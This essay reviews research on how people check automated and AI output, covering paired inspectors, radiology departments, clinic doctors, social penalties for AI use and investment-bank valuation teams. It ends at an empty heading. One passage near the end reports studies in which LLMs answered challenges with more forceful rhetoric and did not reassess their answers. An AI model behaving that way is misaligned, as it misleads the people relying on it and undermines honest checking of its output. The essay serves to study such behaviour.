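A partner's apparent ability affects how much people loaf. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, argued that a person's motivation in a backup system depends on how reliable the rest of the system seems. If a partner seems weak, people may work harder than they would alone, an effect psychologists call social compensation. For example, a code reviewer who knows that her colleague approves everything within a minute may read the code twice.

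*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews earlier experiments on people who check work with a partner. In one, people checked a document after a first reader. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable. In another, some inspectors were told that their partner was very experienced, then saw that the partner had caught only 66% of the flaws. They found as many flaws as inspectors who had been told nothing about experience, so the partner's observed performance apparently influenced them more than the partner's reputation.

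Reviewers therefore need to see that a partner is weak before they can compensate, and an approval alone does not show that. A reviewer who assumes that a careless colleague was careful will tend to loaf in the cases where compensation would be most useful. None of these experiments tested that directly.

Cymek's own two experiments had more encouraging results for pairs. About 60 people in each searched noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. In the first experiment, partners inspected the same images in turn without seeing each other's marks. They showed no sign of loafing and found 70.9% of the targets, against 39.8% for people working alone. Two independent solo inspectors would together have found about 64%. Pairs also raised a few more false alarms, an average of 3.0 per pair against 1.6 per solo inspector over 320 images.

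In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were perfect for three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. They found 3.05 of the nine targets on average, compared with 3.21 for people working alone. Neither difference between second inspectors and people working alone was significant, so any loafing was slight.

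Unlike in the cockpit and chemical plant tasks, both partners in this task had no automated system to rely on and no other duties to fill the time they saved. Either difference could explain why the pairs did so much better.

### Inspecting parts after a robot

A person who reviews an AI tool's work may treat the tool as the other checker. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. About half worked alone, while the others received boards that a robot arm had apparently already checked and marked. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects.

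People working alone found 4.23 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.30. Both groups spent about the same time on each board and inspected nearly all of it. The program could track which areas they inspected because the pictures stayed blurred except where a participant moved the mouse. The researchers suggest that people who worked after the robot looked without taking in what they saw. If so, a manager could not detect the problem by timing reviews or checking that someone had scrolled to the end of a file.

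The evidence is fairly thin. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. It is also unclear whether a sense of teamwork affected the result, since the marks themselves may have drawn attention away from the rest of the board. Showing the marks without calling the robot a teammate would have tested this. Still, people and the robot did well together. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if people left its correct marks alone, the two together found about 98%, compared with roughly 80% for people working alone.

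No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the two-checker design with a current AI tool. The closest study, *Idle Minds* (Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the presence of AI makes team members loaf. The effect varied with how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. The study doesn't show whether two engineers reviewing the same AI-written code would each read less of it. They might loaf more than the plant operators did, because reading unfamiliar code takes far longer than opening two readings.

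### What restores effort

The best-supported remedy is to let people expect feedback on their own work. In the 2013 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, this reduced loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people with partners who expected such feedback checked the system and detected failures about as often as people working alone, and pairs then did better than individuals. These results fit the hypothesis that checking spreads better when it leaves a trace, since people kept checking when they thought someone would see whether they did. But the experiments come from one line of research in Berlin, and the expectation had to last only one session. At work, it would presumably fade if no feedback ever came.

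There is weaker evidence for making a named person responsible. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, telling "glass cockpit" pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Naming the person who approves a decision may do little unless somebody also looks at how that person reached it.

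Having people judge separately helps in some settings. Cymek found no loafing when partners could not see each other's marks, and an earlier experiment on checking chemicals had the same result. In that line of research, the second person's effort fell sharply when they could see a highly reliable partner's results while doing other tasks. But partners in the 2016 chemical plant experiment loafed even though they worked apart and could not see each other's checks. None of these experiments compared pairs who judged separately before a discussion with pairs who talked from the start. The case for judging separately first rests mainly on the theory of information cascades.

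Some participants in Skitka's cockpit experiment heard that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Explaining how people come to rely too much on such aids, and describing the two kinds of error, cut errors of commission from 3.84 with the standard training to 2.59. It had no effect on errors of omission, where the aid gave no instruction that might have aroused suspicion.

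## How doctors take their view of AI from departments and colleagues

Doctors work beside the same colleagues for years, whereas volunteers in the two-checker experiments worked together for about an hour. Doctors also sign their own reports and may face a lawsuit if a report is wrong. Many now use AI routinely. Three-quarters of British radiology departments have it, up from 69% in 2024, according to *More work than relief*, an AuntMinnieEurope trade-press article on a Royal College of Radiologists census. The most common use is to help identify features of interest on scans.

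### Three departments in one hospital

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) followed 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for ten months, starting in January 2019. They watched more than 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans and another for breast cancer on mammograms. A third estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, which helps doctors decide whether to give a child growth hormone.

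The three tools are old now, but the departments are worth comparing because all the tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their output. In each department, the radiologist formed an opinion before looking at the tool's answer. The tool's answer differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the cases the researchers watched.

The chest radiologists treated a disagreement with the tool as a reason to look again. They zoomed in on the spot it had marked, scrolled through neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist found three marks on spots he had not flagged. After examining each, he rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another quickly recognised two marks as bits of bone that can resemble nodules, the small growths that may be cancer. Lebovitz and colleagues call these habits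 "AI interrogation practices". These practices regularly changed the diagnosis, and the radiologists felt surer of their reports even when they overruled the tool.

These radiologists also came to depend on the tool. When a fault kept its results from loading, one messaged and then phoned a technician, put the scan aside, and later reread it several more times before reluctantly reporting without AI.

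The breast radiologists usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them. They had already judged most of those areas harmless, and one complained that the tool picked up every normal scar. They gave no more weight to a missing mark, and would not call off the biopsy of a worrying spot just because the tool had not marked it.

The bone-age radiologists had looked forward to their tool because they considered the task simple pattern recognition. They compare each X-ray with a textbook that has one standard picture per year of age, but the tool gave its estimates in years and months. In one case, a radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between eight and nine, while the tool's estimate was close to ten. She rechecked the X-ray against the textbook, found nothing new and kept her own estimate. She and a colleague discussed whether the tool used the wrist bones, but neither of them knew.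 Software that highlights the areas that most influence the algorithm's estimate already existed, but the hospital had not installed it.

Doctors in all three departments routinely opened the tool's results, but the results regularly affected decisions only in the chest department. Counting clicks would have missed this difference. American breast clinics had bought such tools widely after the government required insurers to pay for using them, which gave clinics a reason to own one whether or not doctors trusted it.

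The researchers did not know which patients turned out to be ill, so they could not tell which department handled its tool best. One breast radiologist had recalled a patient over a spot that the tool had not marked, and a week later a colleague judged the spot benign. Paying attention to the tool might have spared that patient a second visit. But a busy doctor may be right to ignore a tool that marks every scar, and the chest radiologists may have accepted some of their tool's mistakes along with its correct findings.

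### Why only the chest radiologists questioned the tool

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the departments differed in how much the tool reduced doctors' uncertainty, how much time the doctors had, and how much other information they could look at.

The chest radiologists' hardest problem was finding nodules among hundreds of similar white dots, and their tool helped with that. The breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to spot it. Their tool marked suspicious places without explaining why, which gave them more of the decisions they already found hardest. Each of them also saw over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each. An extra minute per patient on the tool's marks would have added more than an hour and a half to the day.

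A CT scan has hundreds of images and many settings, so a radiologist who doubts a mark can usually find more evidence, whereas a hand X-ray is one flat picture. This difference explains what happened in the bone-age department better than what happened in the breast department, where mammograms included three-dimensional views.

None of these explanations requires colleagues to influence one another. Everyone in a department had the same tool, the same kind of image and a similar workload, so each could have developed the same habit independently, as in Shalizi and Thomas's example of friends on a collapsing bridge. Senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. Juniors may have copied seniors, or both may have been responding to the same conditions. One senior radiologist who had come from a hospital without a CT tool now called the tool "mission-critical". She may have been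 influenced by her new colleagues' example or by her own experience of what the tool found.

The researchers did not trace who learned from whom. A better test of influence would compare breast departments in several hospitals that have the same tool and similar workloads. If some departments questioned the tool's marks and others ignored them, working conditions could not fully explain the difference.

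The comparison shows the limits of an institutional rule. Radiologists followed regulatory guidelines to form their own judgement before looking at the AI's. But the guidelines did not cover what to do when the two judgements differed, and the departments handled those cases differently.

### Differences that lasted for years

Doctors in the same organisation do not necessarily become more alike in their view of AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 389 radiologists in one American health system who used a tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off.

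The doctors may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. The researchers cannot tell which. Colleagues' example and improvements to the software's interface might also have contributed.

After five years of AI use, however, some of the radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them. If colleagues had a strong influence on each other, these differences should have shrunk over time. Their persistence is evidence against strong pressure to conform across the whole health system, although each of its eight sites may have had its own custom. The radiologists may also have had little idea how often their colleagues overruled the tool.

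The software recorded how often each radiologist hovered over the tool's alerts with the mouse, a rough measure of how closely they looked. Radiologists who hovered over about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of the flagged clots, while agreement was 81% both for those who hovered over 8% and for those who hovered over 45%. The researchers suggest that the low group tended to bypass the alerts while the high group vetted them. If so, how often a radiologist overrules the tool is a poor guide to how carefully she checks it. A colleague who knew only that rate could not tell whether she behaved like the hospital's chest radiologists or its breast radiologists.

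### What radiologists say about colleagues and reputation

For *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich, all with some experience of AI. Ten said that colleagues' opinions influenced their trust in AI, especially when respected peers or people they knew personally described good experiences with it. This fits the laboratory finding that people adopt a teammate's view of an AI more readily when they find the teammate trustworthy.

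Sixteen said their trust depended on the institution behind the tool, by which they mostly meant its developer. They preferred universities, university hospitals and non-commercial research groups to private companies. They also trusted a tool more if well-known hospitals had adopted it, radiological societies had endorsed it or it had European certification.

The interviewers worked through a list of topics that included the developer's reputation, then counted how many people mentioned each theme. They did not measure how much each theme affected people, so the counts do not show that an institution's name matters more than a colleague's opinion. Seventeen of the 18 interviewees also cited accuracy, and all cited speed or time savings. Two said that a good name might persuade them to try a tool but that its performance would decide whether they kept it.

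A doctor who cannot test a tool herself has good reason to go by reputation, but the recommendations behind that reputation may depend on one another. A hospital may buy a tool because a famous hospital has it, and a professional society may endorse it because many hospitals have bought it. A radiologist may then receive three recommendations that all rest on one judgement, as in an information cascade. A test on her own hospital's patients would give her independent evidence. Some of the radiologists put more trust in tools that local clinicians had helped to test.

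*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar conditions for trust among 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers. Their trust depended on whether their institution endorsed the tool, whether it had been tested locally, and whether it was clear who would answer for a mistake. Participants did not need to have used AI at work, so some of their answers may describe what they expect to want from a tool.

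### The herd and the law at a Singapore clinic

In January 2025, a public clinic in Singapore began putting all its chest X-rays through an AI tool. If the tool classed an X-ray as normal, the clinic's doctor could act on it straight away, and a radiologist reported on it by the next day. X-rays classed as abnormal went to a radiologist for a same-day report. For *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026), Kuang, Fong and colleagues interviewed 20 of the 31 doctors who had used the system.

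One doctor described a "herd effect" in which she might be influenced not to use the tool if many colleagues were not using it. Another said he would use it more if the rest of the team found it useful. Doctors also passed on success stories, including one in which the tool picked up a collapsed lung and the patient received care as a result.

The stories were mostly favourable, whereas distrust spread more easily in the drone experiment. The clinic may have had a good tool, or the doctors may have been reluctant to criticise it. A physician interviewed them at their workplace, and everyone knew that one of the researchers had overseen the tool's introduction. That researcher stopped attending after two sessions, in case his presence discouraged criticism.

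A third doctor thought that a widely used tool of recognised high standard could help protect a doctor legally after a mistake, while a tool still being tested would be no defence. His opinion is plausible, because courts in many countries judge doctors partly by what competent colleagues would have done.

Legal protection gives a doctor a reason to join the majority even if the majority's choice is no evidence of the tool's accuracy. Each doctor who adopts the tool makes it a little safer for the next one to adopt it. Once nearly everyone uses it, a doctor who does not may have to explain why. Doctors could keep using the tool after bad news about it, because even those who privately doubt it are safer doing what others do.

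The effect on checking depends on common practice. If most doctors accept the tool's answer after a glance, a doctor who does the same bears less of the loss from an error and has less reason to check. If most doctors read the X-ray themselves before acting, skipping that step becomes legally risky. The same desire for legal protection could therefore spread either habit.

Some doctors at the clinic refused to adopt a tool just because their colleagues used it. One said that a widely used tool was not necessarily correct, and that she would be the one who had to call the patient back and change the plan if it was wrong.

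In Kuang and colleagues' analysis, the employer's backing and the radiologists' continued involvement were more prominent than peer influence. One doctor found the tool more credible because the whole institution backed it, and he trusted the institution to have added safeguards. Another said that approval from radiologists counted for more because they had taught the clinic's doctors to read X-rays. One doctor, however, disliked the tool's introduction from above and complained that nobody asked why when superiors gave an instruction.

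The radiologists' reports were a real safeguard. In an earlier test at the clinic's chosen setting, the tool caught 93% of abnormal X-rays, but about 9% of those it classed as normal were abnormal. During ten weeks in 2025, it classed 177 of the clinic's X-rays as normal. If the same error rate applied, about 15 of them showed something the tool had missed, which the radiologist's report might catch. It was reasonable for the doctors to accept normal results quickly, largely because of that report. A new doctor who learned to do this there and kept doing it at a clinic without such reports would be taking a much larger risk, perhaps without realising it.

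### The cost of being seen to use AI

When a hospital installs an AI tool for X-rays, everyone in the department knows. But a doctor can consult generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, without telling anyone, and she may have good reason to keep quiet.

In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, to rate a fictional doctor treating a patient with diabetes. Each clinician read one of three versions, chosen at random, in which the doctor used no AI, used it as the main tool for reaching a decision, or used it only to verify one.

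| What the doctor did | Clinical skill (out of 7) | Competence (out of 7) | Patient's overall experience (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| Used AI to verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| Used AI as the main decision tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Using AI only for verification removed a little over half of the penalty in clinical skill ratings. Raters still marked the doctor down for seeking what amounts to a second opinion, even though they considered the technology moderately helpful. They rated it slightly above the midpoint for helping to ensure accurate assessments, and they rated a version customised for their institution higher still.

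Yang and colleagues' explanation is that observers give the AI some of the credit for a good decision and so give the doctor less. Patients often cannot judge medical skill and depend on other clinicians to refer them to someone good, so a doctor whose colleagues think less of her may get fewer patients. However, the experiment measured ratings, not referrals, and used only one medical scenario. Its participants were clinicians who replied to an invitation sent to a mailing list of about 4,000 people, so they may not be typical.

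The penalty also appears outside medicine. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants, in which people who used AI at work both expected and received lower ratings for competence and motivation. In an earlier poster by the same researchers, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), observers thought that employees who got help from AI were lazier and less competent than those who got help elsewhere or none at all. In a hiring task, people who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

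That last result suggests that the penalty may shrink as more people take up AI, although those who adopt it may have been more tolerant to begin with. In software, where AI tools are common, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed engineers identical code and varied only what they were told about how a colleague had written it. The engineers rated the colleague's competence 9% lower when they believed that AI had helped.

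Patients may also judge doctors more harshly for using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic, even when the AI did only administrative work, though the differences were fairly small. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026) found a similar penalty for family doctors whose advertisements mentioned AI.

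It would be natural for doctors to respond by hiding their use of AI, though Yang and colleagues did not test whether they do. In PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Reif says she began her research after employees told her they hesitated to use AI because of how it would look. Industry surveys had also suggested that people were hiding their use.

A doctor who hides her use of AI also has to hide how she checks it. If a chatbot suggests the wrong dose and she catches the error in the drug guide, she cannot tell a trainee about it without admitting that she asked the chatbot. Suppose six of the ten doctors in a department use a chatbot. Five check its answers carefully and say nothing, while the sixth copies an error into a patient's notes and a colleague notices. The only AI user the department knows about is now a careless one. Its members may conclude that careless doctors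 use AI, which strengthens the penalty for using it and gives the other five more reason to keep quiet.

When newcomers see colleagues use an AI tool but don't see them check its output, they tend to overestimate the tool. When doctors hide their use as well, newcomers underestimate how many colleagues use AI and have nobody to show them how to use it carefully. If they try a chatbot, they have to work out alone when to trust its answers. Their department will not write rules for a practice it does not know about.

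A doctor who discloses that she uses AI may also get less help from colleagues. According to *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026), coworkers negatively judge employees who work with AI, and help them less. An AI user who gets less help may also hear fewer warnings about the tool's mistakes.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, "verify" means that the doctor used AI to check her own decision, not that she checked the AI's answer. A follow-up could describe a doctor who asks the AI first and then checks its answer against the guidelines and the patient's records. If raters thought as highly of her as of the doctor who used no AI, hospitals could encourage staff to describe their checks openly. If raters still rated her lower, a doctor would be taking a professional risk by showing a trainee how to question an AI's answer.

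### What trainees learn from senior doctors

Trainee doctors learn much of their work by watching seniors, so it matters whether seniors treat AI sensibly. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI advice. Four of the five studies that compared attitudes by expertise found that experts trusted AI less or considered it less helpful than non-experts did. Findings on behaviour were less consistent, with five studies finding that experts followed AI advice less often and another five finding no clear difference.

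Lower trust among experts can be sensible, since they have less to gain from advice. Two studies also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. But individual clinicians, whatever their experience, often could not tell right advice from wrong. A doctor can avoid some wrong advice just by following less advice overall, as the dermatologists who kept their own diagnoses did.

This makes a senior's scepticism risky for a junior to copy. Suppose a senior and a junior each disagree with an AI in 100 cases, and either the doctor or the AI is right each time. The AI is right in 40 of the senior's cases, so she gets 60 right if she always overrules it. It is right in 70 of the junior's cases, so he gets only 30 right if he copies her and always overrules it, but 70 if he always accepts its answer. He would do better to learn how she decides which answers to doubt, but he can learn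 that only if she explains it or lets him watch.

At the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, trainees had some opportunity to observe how senior radiologists handled the AI tools' results, because radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud to students and residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty). A resident in the chest department could have heard a senior work out why the tool had marked a piece of bone, while one in the breast department could have heard a senior dismiss the tool's marks. If checking spreads when people can observe it, such a reading room is a good place for it to spread. But the researchers were studying how radiologists made diagnoses and did not follow what the trainees did later.

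The interviews with radiologists and clinic doctors include opinions about training but do not measure what trainees learn. Two of the 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich worried that residents who always had AI support would not develop their own judgement. One compared this to learning to drive only in automatic cars. Their concern was constant use of the tool, not the example set by seniors. Jackson and colleagues also do not describe the influence of supervisors or colleagues among the factors in their review. Only two of the 45 studies they reviewed took place in real clinical settings, and only one examined how clinicians' use of AI changed over time, so the studies were poorly suited to finding such an influence.

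Hospital records could provide better evidence. The records that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used identify both the resident or fellow who first interpreted a scan and the senior radiologist who signed the report. If the residents' original drafts survive, researchers could follow residents as they move from a senior who rejects half of the flagged clots to one who accepts nearly all. If residents do not control the rota, they cannot choose seniors who already think as they do. Residents who changed their readings with every new senior would probably be trying to please that senior. If they kept a senior's habit after moving on, they would have learned it, and records of how they used the alerts would help to show whether they had also learned to check them.

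## An investment bank where some teams understood their tools and others did not

Investment banks advise companies on mergers and takeovers, which requires estimating what a company is worth. In some teams, junior bankers run the valuation software and hand over the results, which senior bankers then interpret without them. The junior bankers may miss the kind of explanation a resident can hear in a hospital reading room, such as a senior radiologist's reasons for doubting an AI tool's mark.

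*When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) describes two years of fieldwork with four groups in one investment bank. All four took steps to ensure their analyses were sound, but only some understood how their software worked. The others trusted it without that understanding, a practice Anthony calls black boxing.

The tools were analytical software from before generative AI. Anthony had already written up the fieldwork in a 2018 doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work*. It argues that such tools increasingly contain assumptions that workers would once have made themselves.

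### One valuation, two ways of working

Bankers have no test for a valuation like the biopsy that can eventually show a radiologist whether a spot was cancer. Even a completed sale shows only what one buyer agreed to pay. Bankers therefore depend on what Anthony calls "validating practices", the things people do to confirm that an analysis is trustworthy.

An invented example shows how much can depend on an assumption inside the software. Suppose a client wants to buy a company that should produce $500 million in cash next year, and the client requires a return of 8% a year. If the cash grows at a steady rate g forever, the company is worth

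$500 million / (0.08 − g)

The final figure is $10 billion if growth is 3% and $12.5 billion if it is 4%. Someone who sees only that figure can't tell which growth rate the software used.

In the groups that Anthony calls partitioned, juniors assemble the analysis and run the tools, and only seniors interpret the output. An analyst there might collect a company's figures, check them against its published accounts, run the software and send the partner a valuation of $12.5 billion. The partner compares this with the prices of similar companies. If those sold for between $9 billion and $14 billion, she would accept the valuation, but she would also have accepted $10 billion. Neither she nor the analyst has checked the growth rate used in the valuation.

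In the other groups, juniors and seniors build the analysis together. Juniors assemble and interpret the results, and seniors give feedback on their reasoning and choices. In one of these groups, the same analyst would have to bring the partner an argument along with the number. The partner might ask why this company is worth so much more than its closest competitor. To answer, the analyst would have to trace the figure back through the software to the 4% growth rate, and the two of them would then have to decide whether that rate is plausible.

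Anthony found that both junior and senior bankers in the partitioned groups routinely took the algorithms for granted, while bankers in the co-constructing groups were aware of the algorithms and understood how they could affect the results. Surprisingly, the partitioned groups also had validating practices. This shows that people can diligently check a tool's output, and teach newcomers to do the same, without anyone learning what the tool does.

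Black boxing is often harmless. Hardly anyone knows how a spreadsheet calculates a square root, and their valuations are no worse for it. It becomes a problem when users don't realise that a tool's output depends on an assumption experts would disagree about, such as how fast a company will grow.

### How each rank can credit the other with understanding

Seniors in the partitioned groups understood the tools no better than their juniors. One plausible explanation is that each rank assumed the other understood them. A partner sees an analyst use the software every day and produce tidy reports, so she assumes he knows how it works. The analyst sees the partner draw confident conclusions from those reports in front of clients, so he assumes she would notice if the software had done something strange. Each has good evidence that the other is competent at these tasks, but not that the other understands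 the software.

Either could find out by asking, but the question is embarrassing. Later research by Matt Beane and Anthony suggests how senior bankers deal with that. UCSB's summary of the work, *Inverted apprenticeships*, describes 18 months of fieldwork in investment banking. Some seniors acted as if little had changed and used their status to get juniors to quietly teach them about new software. They gained only a superficial understanding and couldn't use the tools themselves. A partner who has learned the vocabulary this way will probably sound well informed to the next analyst, who then has even less reason to ask.

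This differs from the loafing in the two-checker experiments, where both people had the same thing to check. In a partitioned team, both people can do everything their job requires without either of them examining the growth rate, because neither job includes checking it. Asking them to try harder would probably help them catch more typing errors and implausible totals, but it would do little to help them catch a wrong assumption that gives a plausible total.

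### What happened to the valuations and the analysts

Anthony found that black boxing affected the bankers' analyses and held back juniors' expertise, with consequences for their careers. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes some of the detail second-hand. The analysts pulled raw reports from systems that gathered financial data from the web, and senior partners interpreted them. The unstated reasons were sensible enough, since this kept inexperienced people from making mistakes close to the client and saved partners time explaining.

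One group ignored this emerging standard practice, and its analysts worked with the partners on the interpretation. This way, the group discovered that its software packages sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

Knowing that two packages disagree is useful even if nobody can say which is right. If their valuations differ by $2 billion, at least one must be off by $1 billion or more. Comparing tools is therefore a way to check them when there is no correct answer to look up, but someone has to think to run both and see the results side by side. According to Beane, the discrepancy might have gone unnoticed if the analysts had not been involved in interpreting the results.

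Working together was slower, and because the analysts had to handle a wider range of methods at great speed, they made mistakes that were difficult to catch. Co-construction may therefore have increased one kind of error while exposing another. Beane's account doesn't show which effect was larger, and the bankers who preferred to split the work weren't necessarily foolish.

The case for working together is stronger over several years. Beane writes that the analysts in this group learned to manage the whole valuation process, which prepared them for more senior roles. An analyst in a partitioned group who gets promoted has to start interpreting output from tools she has only ever operated. Juniors will then follow her example, and she can't show them how to question assumptions she never learned were there. If this happens, black boxing can pass from one generation of bankers to the next without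 anyone recommending it.

Bloomberg Tax's *Junior Bankers Say Grunt Work Matters as AI Takes On Hated Tasks* (2025) reports that junior bankers worry about what they might miss if AI does the drudgery, and ICAEW (2026), the English accountancy body, reports similar concerns about junior accountants. Anthony's study suggests that these worries are only partly right. Juniors in the partitioned groups assembled the analysis, but doing so didn't teach them how the software worked. They lacked the chance to discuss what the results meant. A bank could automate much of the assembling and still train its analysts well if it included them in that discussion, though they would need to know enough about the inputs to follow it.

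### What four groups can and can't show

One clear case is enough to support Anthony's finding that people can validate an analysis without understanding the tool, and two years of close observation is a good way to establish one. The claim that the division of labour *causes* the lack of understanding is much harder to support.

The pattern could fairly easily be a coincidence. Anthony writes of groups in the plural for both ways of working, which implies two of each. If two of the four groups happened to understand their tools for unrelated reasons, there would be a one in six chance that they were the two co-constructing groups. (Beane mentions only one group that worked together, and a three-to-one split would make the chance one in four.) The comparison by itself is therefore weak evidence, but an ethnographer who spends two years with bankers also sees how their habits work.

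Several other explanations are also possible. A group that estimates the value of unusual companies may have to examine its assumptions because the standard ones don't fit, and it may need juniors' help for the same reason. A group head who cares about methods may both question the software and enjoy teaching. Curious analysts may seek out such a head, or get hired by one. Selection is a particular concern if Beane is right that the group that worked together was defying the usual practice, because people who do that are probably unusual in other ways.

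The causation could even be reversed. If partners take the software for granted, they see running it as clerical work and find nothing to discuss with an analyst. Partners who know that the packages disagree have a reason to keep the analyst in the room.

Another essay in Anthony's thesis followed one work group over time and found that departures prompted shifts in how it used technology. This fits the idea that a group's way of working depends on particular people. It is hard to conclude more, because a person who leaves may have been a teacher, a sceptic or the only one who knew how to run the old program.

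A bank could test the argument without reorganising itself. For each new deal, a group could toss a coin to decide whether the analyst helps interpret the report or only hands it over. The same partners and analysts would work under both arrangements, and chance would balance the types of deal between them. Afterwards, someone could ask each partner and analyst separately which assumptions mattered most to the valuation. Analysts would carry some of what they learned from one deal to the next, which would make the difference between the arrangements look smaller than it is, so a clear difference would be quite convincing.

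### Juniors who work with generative AI

Anthony's argument may not fully apply to generative AI. In *"Collaborating" with AI* (2023), Anthony, Bechky and Fayard argue that AI departs from the technologies researchers had studied before, and that people should study it as part of a whole system of design, implementation and use. Nobody can open a language model and find the assumption behind a sentence the way a banker could, in principle, find the growth rate in a valuation package. For most users, understanding the tool therefore has to mean knowing where it tends to fail.

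The closest evidence from finance is about bookkeeping. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analysed transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI accounting software. The software attaches a confidence score to its suggestions. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* that senior accountants stepped in when confidence fell, while juniors were more likely to accept suggestions at face value even when the software marked them as uncertain.

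The researchers are more cautious. In a passage that CFO Dive quotes, they say only that less experienced accountants might follow the AI despite a low score, or might underuse its suggestions. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* likewise presents seniors' better reading of the scores as a possible explanation for their larger gains from AI. It is a reasonable guess, but the study didn't compare ways of dividing the work, and seniors who learned bookkeeping before AI had training that no division of labour can now reproduce. It is also a little hard to reconcile with the bank, where seniority didn't protect against black boxing. Experience probably helps most when the senior once did the task by hand.

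Studies of management consultants suggest individual choice as another rival explanation. In an experiment that MIT Sloan describes, 244 junior associates and consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used AI to advise a fictional company about its brands. Some delegated the whole job to the AI, some went back and forth with it constantly, and others used it only for selected steps. In Fortune (2026), the researchers write that those who delegated everything gained neither subject knowledge nor skill with AI, while those who used it selectively deepened their subject knowledge.

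The full delegators look much like the bankers who treated their software as a black box, but no partner had assigned them that role. Consultants given the same task and tool chose different ways to divide the work with it. If temperament has that much influence in an exercise, it could also explain some of the difference between groups at a bank. But one assignment is a short time to gain or lose expertise, and the consultants who chose to delegate may already have been less interested in learning.

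Something like the partitioned arrangement may be appearing among software developers without anyone planning it. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study based on 13 interviews about interns and junior developers, found that AI had shifted their questions to seniors from "how do I do this" to "is this correct?" Juniors now bring finished work for seniors to judge. A senior who only answers yes or no does the interpretation for the junior. Asking the junior why she thinks the work is correct would return some of that task to her, and it may take only a minute or two longer, but a busy senior has an obvious reason to give the short answer.

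Interviewees in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) said that failure was no longer a source of learning once they used generative AI. One said that seniors are people who know how work should not be done, and that juniors now lack the bad examples to learn this from. AI still produces bad examples, but a junior learns from them only if someone points out what is wrong, which again depends on how the senior responds.

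Some evidence is more encouraging. The junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* described reviewing code before accepting it, refusing to use what they didn't understand and practising without AI. However, they tended to see dependence on AI as a problem for juniors in general but deny it in themselves, so their descriptions may be flattering. In *Navigating Professional Skepticism in the Age of AI*, seven junior auditors in Sweden gave answers suggesting that AI redirects their scepticism without replacing it, though seven self-reports are weak evidence of how many errors they catch.

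Generative AI also creates a difficulty that the bankers didn't have. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes research on 244 BCG consultants in which AI models, when challenged, produced more forceful arguments for their answers instead of reassessing them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the AI flooded people with unrequested data and analyses. If a partner asks an analyst why the growth rate is 4%, and the analyst passes the question to a chatbot, he may return with three persuasive paragraphs but no better idea of whether 4% is right. The questioning that made co-construction work would then add text without improving anyone's understanding. To avoid this, the analyst has to look for evidence outside the conversation, such as the company's accounts or his own calculation.

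### Whether juniors can teach seniors about AI

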